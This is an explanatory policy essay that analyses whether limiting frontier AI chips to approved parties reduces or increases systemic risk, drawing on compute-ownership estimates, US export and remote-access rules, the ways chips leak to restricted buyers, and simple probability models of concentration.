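# Does limiting frontier AI chips to approved parties lower or raise systemic risk?

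## What is concentrated, and what systemic risk means here

Advanced AI models run on specialised processors, and only a few companies design the fastest ones. Governments, especially the United States, increasingly decide who may buy these chips, and suppliers also choose whom to serve. An access restriction is any rule or supplier decision that limits the most powerful chips, or remote use of them, to approved parties, meaning firms, data centres or chip designers that hold a licence, appear on a list or fall under an exemption. Such a restriction may prevent disasters by leaving the chips with fewer and better supervised holders, but it may also make hospitals, banks and public agencies depend on the same few suppliers, so that one failure reaches all of them.

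A frontier chip is one of the most powerful processors used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). Training adjusts the billions of internal numbers that make up a model, while running the model, called inference, computes answers for users. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a frontier chip does many of these multiplications in parallel. US export rules measure a chip's power as total processing performance (TPP), the operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. To add up different kinds of chips, researchers tend to use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's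 peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This ratio comes from the chips' specifications, and their relative performance on real workloads will differ.

Developers need so many chips because training on only a few would take too long. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, so a single chip would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or roughly 317 years. Ten thousand chips would need twelve days at full speed, or about a month at 40% of full speed. The chips must also be close together and connected by fast links, because they constantly exchange intermediate results. Serving users then takes as much compute again (compute is the computing capacity that chips supply, owned or rented). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing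 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and training on one side and inference for around a billion users on the other. Its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for some 1.5 million average American homes.

### Making, owning and permission

People who call this market concentrated may mean any of three things.

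People who say AI chips are concentrated may mean that few firms make them. Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips from five designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. All except Huawei rely mainly on one contract manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Or they may mean that few firms own and run the chips. Oracle, for instance, rents out computing capacity on a very large scale, using processors that other companies designed.

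The last place concentration can arise is in permission, which depends more on law and supplier policy than on engineering or money. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that under this rule a factory needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless their designer is "approved" or "authorized", and that a designer headquartered in Israel cannot obtain "authorized" status. Such a rule reduces the number of potential competitors well before anyone builds a data centre.

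Chip production, ownership and permission can be concentrated to different degrees. If a government licensed a thousand small data centres, all of them might still use Nvidia chips. Five buyers could also take most of the world's output without any licensing requirement, which is close to what happened in 2024 and 2025.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, and Meta about a tenth. Giant owners of clouds and data centres like these are called hyperscalers.

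The 71% figure is an estimate that Epoch AI bases on company disclosures and analysts' reports. It counts a chip when the vendor books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before the chip is in use. Some of the compute credited to technology companies may belong partly to outside investors or data centre developers, in which case the estimate overstates the hyperscalers' share. It also understates how much compute hyperscalers control, because Microsoft gets some of its capacity from smaller cloud firms and rents it to its own customers.

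Owning is also different from using. When a company rents chips from a cloud provider, Epoch AI credits them to the provider. A separate set of estimates therefore covers the compute that five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, actually had at their disposal in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
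|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis |

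The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much for anyone to say with confidence which had more. The ranges are widest for the Google and Meta laboratories because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and much of the rest serves recommendation systems and other products. Third parties estimated that in mid-2025 Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the source of these details, concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

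That conclusion depends on an assumption about how long chips take to go from sale to operation. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers had 38% of them. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the five developers had just over half.

A study of risk needs to count both the owners of data centres and the users. The owner of a data centre can switch it off, and a fire or a bad software update there stops every tenant. The user decides what to train and what to release. Renting creates ties between owners and users that a list of rival developers doesn't show. Google supplies compute to its own laboratory and to Anthropic, and has signed cloud deals with OpenAI and Meta. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from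 its competitor xAI.

### How much concentration would exist anyway

Chip licensing cannot explain the 71%, because the only worldwide licensing rule never operated during the period in which the hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points. The Biden administration issued that rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* says it would have required a licence worldwide for certain advanced chips. Companies had to comply from 15 May, but two days before that date the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, as BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The formal repeal followed in November 2026.

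Narrower, older chip controls stayed in effect after May 2025, as the National Law Review noted at the time. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Keeping large buyers out raises the share of those who remain. This effect builds over time because the world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025, so most of it was sold under the controls.

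By a rough calculation, five companies' share of the world's AI compute would have stayed at 63%, instead of rising to 71%, if Chinese firms had bought a further 11% of all tracked compute, taken from all other owners in proportion to their holdings. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so this would be some 2.3 million, about as much as Meta owned. That is a large but not absurd amount, so the controls on China may well explain part of the increase. They cannot explain why the share is so high overall, since the five companies would still own 63% even on this generous assumption.

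Money is the more obvious cause. Hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expects the whole industry's spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Few firms can keep up. The use of compute may soon concentrate faster than its ownership. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at those relative rates, they would hold about 80% within five years. That calculation doesn't include any licensing rule. Measuring the effect of an access restriction therefore means estimating how much concentration it adds to a market that was already concentrating.

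### Two meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it through studies of the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008, in which the failure of some institutions brought down others connected to them. One of the most cited definitions in that literature refers to "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its individual parts. On this view, connections make a risk systemic, whatever the size of the institutions involved. Even a small bank can be a systemic risk if enough others have lent to it.

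In AI, systemic risk in this network sense is the risk that one failure or harmful act spreads through shared dependence and damages a whole sector or society. A dependent system is any product, service or institution that runs on another company's model or compute. If a hundred dependent systems need one data centre and have no substitute ready, that data centre is a single point of failure. If they use several suppliers that all go down for one shared reason, such as a fault in a chip that all the suppliers bought, engineers call this a common-cause failure. Hacker and colleagues similarly distinguish the failure of one widely adopted model from the failure of several models together, which can happen when similar training data gives them the same errors.

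The EU AI Act defines systemic risk differently, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the Union market and can spread at scale along the value chain. Hacker and colleagues think it is a mistake to start from what a model can do. They argue that an older or smaller model embedded in many hospitals or banks can do systemic damage even if it is far from the frontier, and that a model can lose its systemic status merely because a stronger one has appeared, even though its users and faults haven't changed. They accept that lawmakers may have practical reasons to put the heaviest duties on the largest models, such as sparing small firms, but want the law to treat that as a choice about enforcement rather than part of the definition.

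The two meanings overlap. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists dangers that come from a model's capabilities, namely weapons development, offensive hacking and loss of human control. It also says that systemic risk grows with a model's reach, and mentions disruptions of critical sectors and a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city.

The difference matters for chip policy because the same restriction can lower one risk and raise the other. Suppose a hundred hospitals use AI services from twenty suppliers, five hospitals to each. A government then approves only four suppliers, and each ends up with twenty-five hospitals. Risk in the capability sense has probably gone down, because someone could now train, steal or lose control of a dangerous model in four places instead of twenty, provided the other sixteen firms cannot get chips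 another way.

The network sense needs some arithmetic. Let every supplier fail on 1% of days, independently of the others. On an average day one hospital is without service, before the restriction and after it. Yet the pattern is entirely different:

| | Twenty suppliers | Four suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals down on an average day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which at least one supplier fails | 18% | 4% |
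| Days on which 25 or more hospitals are down | about 1 in 700,000 | 4%, or 1 in 25 |

Bad days become rarer but much worse. Whether that is a loss depends on how harm grows with the number of hospitals affected. If five hospitals fail, ambulances can drive to the next one, but if twenty-five fail at once, a quarter of them, there may be nowhere to go, and the damage is then far more than five times as great. If the damage were only five times as great, the restriction would do no additional harm overall, and any improvement in reliability from better supervision would be a net benefit.

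The example assumes that the twenty suppliers fail independently. If they all rent from the same hyperscaler or run the same underlying model, the hospitals were already exposed to a common-cause failure before the restriction, so the restriction reduces safety by less than the table suggests.

Nobody knows how far such calculations apply to real economies. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It found no established method for modelling the effects of such failures in AI, and little research on predicting them. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy, and no section replaces the one on concentration. Anyone quantifying the network risk of a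 chip restriction has to borrow from finance, engineering and the record of past outages.

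## How access is limited to approved parties, and how it leaks

The United States restricts frontier chips mainly through export law, which continues to apply to American technology after it leaves the country. For example, a chip made in Taiwan with US technology is still subject to that law after a Malaysian company builds it into a server. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the most important rule at present. It has been in force since 19 November 2026, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. A presidential order required the rule to use "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but both terms refer to the same chips.

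### The limit on rented compute

The rule is largely an attempt to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. A supplier now needs a licence to send frontier chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The restricted countries are Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as being from the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the rule also covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai group.

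A data centre goes over the limit of 12 million TPP with its 758th H100. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. TPP multiplies the number of trillions by the bit length, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832, and 12 million divided by 15,832 is 757.96. By the National Law Review's count, that is 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough.

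A company that rented 758 H100s and ran them at 40% of their top speed would need about 380 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates, had about 800 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The limit is therefore far below a frontier developer's scale, and a Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips for research or a small product without anyone applying for a licence.

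The rule adds up a customer's chips across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading them over several buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they operate together. If 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia work as one system, they count as 800. According to the law firm, the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must also add up the access it gives to separate Chinese customers, so twenty start-ups that rent 100 H100s each might be within the limit or well over it.

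The licence requirement can also arise long after the chips have arrived. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as an in-country "transfer", which export law already covers. An operator that starts renting large amounts of compute to a Chinese company therefore needs a licence, even if the chips never move and someone else imported them. Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 if the volume is "significant", which BIS did not define.

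Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to control the renting of computing capacity. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise cloud companies that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court that shared these doubts could strike down the control on renting but leave the licences for shipments in place.

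BIS maintains that part of the ban has existed since 2023. It reads an older control on chips exported "for" a Chinese company as already covering data centres where such a company used more than half of the compute. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the older test applies once the Chinese company uses more than 5,000 of them, while the new test applies at 758. The older test is stricter in centres with fewer than about 1,500 H100s.

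### Customer checks

Companies do most of the policing. A supplier has "knowledge" of a forbidden use if it is aware that the use is highly probable, and it must collect evidence to the contrary. It must obtain the data centre's own customer screening, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide this, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

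The duty extends to the customers of the data centre's customers. If a Japanese software firm rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and trains a model on them for a company in Shenzhen, that counts as access for the Shenzhen company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, merely providing a model to that company can count too. So a chip seller in California may need to know about a contract between two companies it does no business with.

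These checks depend heavily on companies that profit from approving the customer. The data centre collects rent from the customers it screens, and the chip supplier is paid only if it accepts the order. The presumption of knowledge helps because a supplier can no longer protect itself by not asking questions, but it helps less when a buyer provides false documents that look complete.

### Who may buy chips, and whose designs a factory may make

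The rule also requires a licence for frontier chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS cites the risk of diversion, where chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. Officials decide case by case. They consider US national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

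Buyers with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement. For their orders, the supplier files a monthly report listing the parties, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured country group but kept the licence requirement for frontier chips, except where the buyers and users are on a list of approved parties. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the listed parties are UAE government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). All five hyperscalers are on the list. G42 and Core42 are approved for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. After that, they must have become "U.S. companies" or apply for individual approval. Everyone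 else can apply for a licence, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that officials will presume in favour of granting it.

Access to factories similarly depends on a designer's status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that certain advanced chips are data-centre chips, which need a licence, unless the factory can show otherwise. The easiest way to do so is to make the chips for a designer BIS trusts. "Approved" designers have applied and passed a government review. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) says that designers that apply by 31 December 2026 may hold the provisional "authorized" status for 180 days. BIS expected the later deadline to produce about 20 more approved designers.

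In November, factories lost two of the ways to show that a chip from a designer in the five newly controlled countries is not meant for data centres. A Malaysian start-up that wants a Taiwanese factory to make an advanced chip will now generally need "approved" status first, because Malaysian designers, like Israeli ones, cannot become "authorized".

### One Malaysian data centre, two buyers

Suppose either Microsoft or a Malaysian company wants to buy 10,000 B200s for a planned data centre in Malaysia. The chips have a combined TPP of 360 million, thirty times the limit for Chinese customers.

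| Step | Microsoft | Malaysian operator |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | No licence, monthly reports by the supplier | Licence, case by case |
| Screening customers | Necessary | Necessary |
| Renting 334 or more B200s to Chinese companies | Licence | Licence |
| Selling the used chips to another Malaysian company | Licence | Licence |
| Selling the used chips to a US company | No licence, monthly reports | No licence, monthly reports |

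Microsoft and the Malaysian operator have the same duties towards their tenants. According to WilmerHale, the control on remote access has no exception for data centres that US companies operate. When buying chips, however, Microsoft can plan an opening date, while the Malaysian operator has to ask its lenders to finance a building whose chips may arrive late or not at all. If a B200 rents for $3 an hour, a three-month delay costs the owner of 10,000 chips about $65 million in revenue. The Malaysian operator faces the same problem with every later order, and used chips can move from Malaysian to American owners more easily than the other way.

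The rule therefore seems to push ownership of chips in Malaysia towards US hyperscalers. This is an inference from its wording, and the rule, only weeks old, is too new for ownership figures to show whether it is right. Ownership of buildings is less affected. A Malaysian company could own the land, the halls and the power connection and lease them to Microsoft, which would bring its own chips. The company might even own the chips if all its tenants are American, since the exemption covers an American "end user" as well as an American recipient. It is not yet clear how BIS will apply that wording to a rented data centre.

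Some evidence supports the inference. The UAE list shows BIS using American ownership as a substitute for individual vetting, to the point that G42 can keep its access by becoming a US company. Local operators may also lose more tenants than the hyperscalers to the limit on renting. The National Law Review describes data centres built in Southeast Asia to supply compute to China, and local firms probably relied on such customers more than the hyperscalers did.

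There is also evidence against this. The hyperscalers' share of the world's compute had already risen to 71% before Malaysia needed any licence, so they might have bought most of these chips anyway. If officials approve nearly every Malaysian application within a few weeks, the exemption will be worth little. American policy could also turn against American owners. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the president has talked of restricting data centres that US companies operate abroad, although it is unclear whether a policy will follow. Malaysia also plans its own requirements for all owners. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

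### Two earlier rules, and what all of them are for

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have reached much further, sorting countries into tiers with different conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. Trusted operators could have become "validated end users" and received chips for their data centres without a separate licence for each delivery. Small buyers outside the embargoed countries could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Industry and allied governments protested, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts, and the repeal in November ended the tiers and the validation scheme.

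This history affects any estimate of how much concentration the restrictions cause. Under the Diffusion Rule, an operator in Poland or India might have had reason to sell to a hyperscaler. Under the present rule, the pressure on ownership is strongest in six countries, the five new ones and the UAE. A data centre in an allied country like Japan mainly has to screen its customers.

In January 2026, the US government loosened its controls on chip sales to China. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would deny every sale of frontier chips there. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919, both qualify, but Nvidia's B200 doesn't.

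An exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders for American customers. It may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it has shipped to users in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to sell up to 500,000 to China, which is about 660 times as much compute as a Chinese company may rent abroad before a licence is required. Beyond that threshold, both buying chips directly and renting compute abroad require a licence, but US officials know more about the buyer when the chips are sold directly. That buyer must screen its remote users, and its supplier must list those from China and six other countries.

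An independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial interest in the deal, must also examine each shipment, or a sample of it, before it leaves. The laboratory tests the chips' speed and memory to make sure the seller does not ship something faster than it declared. The tests do not cover the safety of models trained on the chips.

BIS expected the new policy to bring in 100 more licence applications a year. This forecast cannot be used to estimate how many chips China will get, because one application may cover a handful of servers or an entire data centre.

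All these rules are meant to protect national security. The November rule cites the dangers of better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, the theft of algorithms, and "weaponized disinformation". Some of these would also be systemic harms, but the rule addresses them only when the user comes from a restricted country. An American company that buys 100,000 chips for Malaysia does not have to show that its models are safe or that its data centre has a backup.

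These rules are meant to protect national security, so any effect they have on systemic risk, good or bad, is a by-product. Under an exception for recommender systems, a Chinese company may rent any amount of compute for software that only ranks products, videos or posts, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A ranking system with hundreds of millions of users could still do systemic harm in the network sense if it failed or promoted the wrong things. Similarly, if a Malaysian bank moves from a local operator to a hyperscaler that already serves its competitors, the banking sector's shared dependence grows, but the licensing criteria give officials no reason to treat this as a drawback.

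### How chips and compute get past the rules

The simplest way to leak chips is to sell them to a permitted buyer and then move them. Ninety-five servers holding 758 H100s would fit into one or two shipping containers. The export papers may be correct on the day of the sale. Unless officials can locate chips remotely, they learn of a later move only from a site visit, a tip-off or a discrepancy in the records.

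Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled to China, and the trade figures that first drew attention to the problem are a poor guide. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips probably went on to China. But Chinese companies could apparently rent them legally where they were, which was cheaper and safer than smuggling them. An estimate that counted all the "excess" imports as smuggled would therefore be much too high.

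Even a low leakage rate would mean many chips. If 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 had reached unapproved parties, those 200,000 could perform 10²⁵ operations in a day and a half at 40% of their top speed. Smuggled chips would rarely be in one place, though. A hundred clusters of 2,000 chips without fast links between them are far less useful for training a frontier model than a single cluster of 200,000, but they work well for running existing models and for many smaller experiments.

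Rented compute can leak piecemeal too. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, 7,000 in all, without any operator exceeding the limit, because the rule adds up only data centres that work together. Chips scattered this way are also more useful for serving customers than for training one large model.

The November rule has a much bigger gap inside the United States. It does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips installed there, as the National Law Review notes, because the chips have not left the country. American officials can at least inspect the data centres and question their operators. But if the aim is to keep Chinese developers away from large amounts of compute, a rule that covers 758 chips in Osaka and none in Texas does not fit that aim well, and other laws would have to cover the chips in the United States.

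Front companies are harder to deal with. A Chinese group that wants 5,000 chips can ask a business partner in Dubai or Singapore to set up a company with a website and a plausible product, and rent the compute in its name. Screening therefore has to cover indirect ownership and control, and the National Law Review quotes BIS's concern about avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A shareholder register would show that a company is a subsidiary, but not that its sole shareholder is a family friend who takes instructions by telephone. The front company's use of the chips might give it away, for instance if it has four employees and trains a very large model in Chinese, but data centre operators usually promise not to look at their customers' work.

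The last kind of leak comes from a buyer trusted by the supplier or the government. The best-known example is the allegations against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that advertises a partnership with Nvidia, which remain unproven. In 2025 Megaspeed was accused of illegally shipping advanced Nvidia chips to China. The company said in December there was no evidence of such exports, and Singapore has said it is investigating. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its chips. These details come from an Associated Press report that Head Topics summarised in *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO After Affair Raises Security Concerns*.

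In the autumn of 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies suspected a former Megaspeed executive of passing information to Beijing, and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, had been in a relationship with her. The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* adds that Beijing denies the claim and that Nvidia, which has begun an inquiry, saw "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised. On 5 November the House Committee on Foreign Affairs called on Huang to appear at a closed briefing. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that he resigned a week later, after further reports about his private life, and that Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive.

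This shows why it is risky to let sellers vet their own customers, though it doesn't prove that any chips went to China. BIS relies on Nvidia and its distributors to notice when a buyer's story is implausible, and a personal tie between the two companies could make people slower to ask questions, even if nobody intended it.

Megaspeed's accounts also indicate roughly how many chips one intermediary can hold. Its total assets grew about ninetyfold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion. If those assets were all chips at $40,000 each, including their share of the servers, Megaspeed would have held about 75,000, or about 1% of the compute sold worldwide by then. The true number must be lower because a company has other assets. A hundred companies would need to hold 750 chips each to match that upper limit.

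### Fewer intermediaries, larger losses

That comparison suggests an argument for a short list of approved parties, because officials can properly check ten companies but not a hundred. The argument is sound, but a simple model shows what it leaves out.

Suppose a million chips go abroad through intermediaries, 5% of which are dishonest and would divert a tenth of their chips each year. Inspectors can do ten thorough audits a year, and an audit prevents the diversion 80% of the time. They can audit a tenth of the intermediaries each year if there are a hundred of equal size, or all of them if there are only ten.

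| | 100 intermediaries | 10 intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held by each | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips a dishonest one tries to divert | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average loss per year | 4,600 chips | 1,000 chips |
| Chance of losing 10,000 chips or more in a year | 1.7% | 9.6% |

The short list reduces the average loss by almost four fifths, entirely because the audits cover everyone. But it makes a very large loss more than five times as likely, because one dishonest company that deceives its auditor can now cause it, whereas before it took ten at once. The average loss matters more for small uses of stolen compute, but the risk of a very large loss matters more for training a dangerous model, which needs many chips in one place.

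For the short list to win on both counts in this example, either audits would have to succeed about 97% of the time instead of 80%, or vetting before approval would have to ensure that fewer than 1% of approved companies were dishonest. Neither standard is absurd for a handful of closely supervised firms, but both are demanding.

The advantage can also disappear if a large intermediary can mislead its auditors or has powerful friends at the supplier or in government. The success rate might then fall to 10%. In that case, the average loss would be 4,500 chips, about the same as with a hundred intermediaries, and the chance of losing 10,000 or more would be 37%. But a company with a large honest business has more to lose from being caught. Microsoft, for example, would hardly risk its access to chips for the profit on a few thousand smuggled H100s.

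That is a reasonable defence of the exemption for American buyers, who must file reports but do not need a licence in the five countries. However, it relies on the owner being honest, and a front company can get access through an honest hyperscaler by passing as one of its many ordinary customers.

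## How fewer holders could lower the risk, and when they do not

Even if officials could stop every diverted shipment, the effect of limiting frontier chips to fewer holders on the risk of disaster would still depend on who those holders were and what they did with the chips. The usual argument for limits is mostly right that governments can control chips more easily than anything else that goes into AI, but it also assumes that fewer holders mean fewer chances for a disaster.

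### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that outsiders can detect large numbers of chips, owners can withhold them and inspectors can count them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, so its owner needs a large building, a power connection and permits. Only about 140 data centres in the world were above 100 megawatts in 2023. The largest clusters have grown since then and are even harder to hide. Small clusters are easier to hide. A cluster of 758 H100s, the size at which the American limit on rented compute begins to apply, draws about one megawatt, roughly as much as 800 American homes, and would fit into an ordinary industrial building.

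Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access to it, and the computing capacity one user is using is unavailable to others. Nobody can cut off access to an algorithm or model once it is public, because anyone who has downloaded it can make more copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

These properties would let a government do more than keep a list of buyers. Sastry and colleagues suggest, for example, that a cloud company could refuse to run a large new model until its developer had submitted the results of an audit. They don't want to leave the decision to the cloud company, which earns money by running the model. With five large holders, a regulator could plausibly check every such case. But the regulator can't learn which models a data centre runs from its location alone, so the owner would still have to report this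 or admit inspectors.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go further and propose that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared stock, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would also verify that owners really had scrapped old chips. They base the comparison on the idea that compute determines what an AI can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its performance on standard tests.

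Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal is mainly about keeping chips from terrorists and small pariah states. It would exempt companies with a good compliance record from licensing if they reported every resale, whereas the present American exemption depends on where a buyer is headquartered. They also warn against concentrating everything in one national project, because rival states would expect it to dominate them and might sabotage it first. The comparison with uranium therefore supports excluding the most dangerous holders, but doesn't by itself justify limiting chips to a short list of companies.

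### The arithmetic of fewer holders

The case for a short list usually starts from a simple formula. Suppose each of *n* holders has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. Each avoids one with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 39% with fifty holders and about 5% with five. On these figures, cutting the number of holders from fifty to five would lower the risk by about seven-eighths, which would justify considerable expense and inconvenience.

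But the calculation leaves out what happens to the chips of the other forty-five. If the five remaining holders get all of them, each has ten times as much compute as before. It may train ten times as many experimental models, or run ten times as many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). If its chance of causing a disaster also grows tenfold, to 10%, the total risk is 41%, slightly higher than it was with fifty holders. Everything depends on how quickly the danger from one holder grows with its compute:

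| If a holder's compute grows tenfold, its yearly risk | Risk per holder | Risk from five holders |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 1% | 5% |
| grows with the square root of compute | 3.2% | 15% |
| grows in proportion to compute | 10% | 41% |
| grows faster than compute (power of 1.5) | 32% | 85% |

The restriction leaves the overall risk unchanged if each of the five holders has a yearly risk of about 9.6%. To halve the overall risk, the five would each have to keep their yearly risk to about 4.3%, so each chip would have to be less than half as dangerous in their hands as before.

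Having fewer, larger holders could lower the risk. A security team costs much the same whether it protects 10,000 chips or 100,000, so a large holder can afford a better one. Inspectors can also watch five holders more closely than fifty. But a large holder can train models that a small one cannot, and some dangers may appear only in those models. A disaster at a large holder could also do more damage, and the formula covers only whether a disaster happens, not how severe it is.

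The formula also assumes that all holders are equally dangerous. Suppose forty-nine of the fifty are careful, each with a yearly risk of 0.2%, and one is reckless, with a risk of 30%. The total risk is about 37%. Removing only the reckless holder reduces it to 9%. Removing forty-five careful holders instead leaves it at 31%, even if none of their chips go to the remaining holders. Excluding the reckless holder therefore lowers the risk far more than shortening the list does, but a government that cannot identify that holder may well leave it on the list.

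### One mistaken judgement out of many

Holders can cause harm without being reckless. Suppose several developers have each built a model that could help with both vaccines and biological weapons, and each must decide whether to publish it. They all want what is best for the world, but they judge the risks differently. If any one of them publishes, everyone has the model, so the most optimistic developer in effect decides for all of them.

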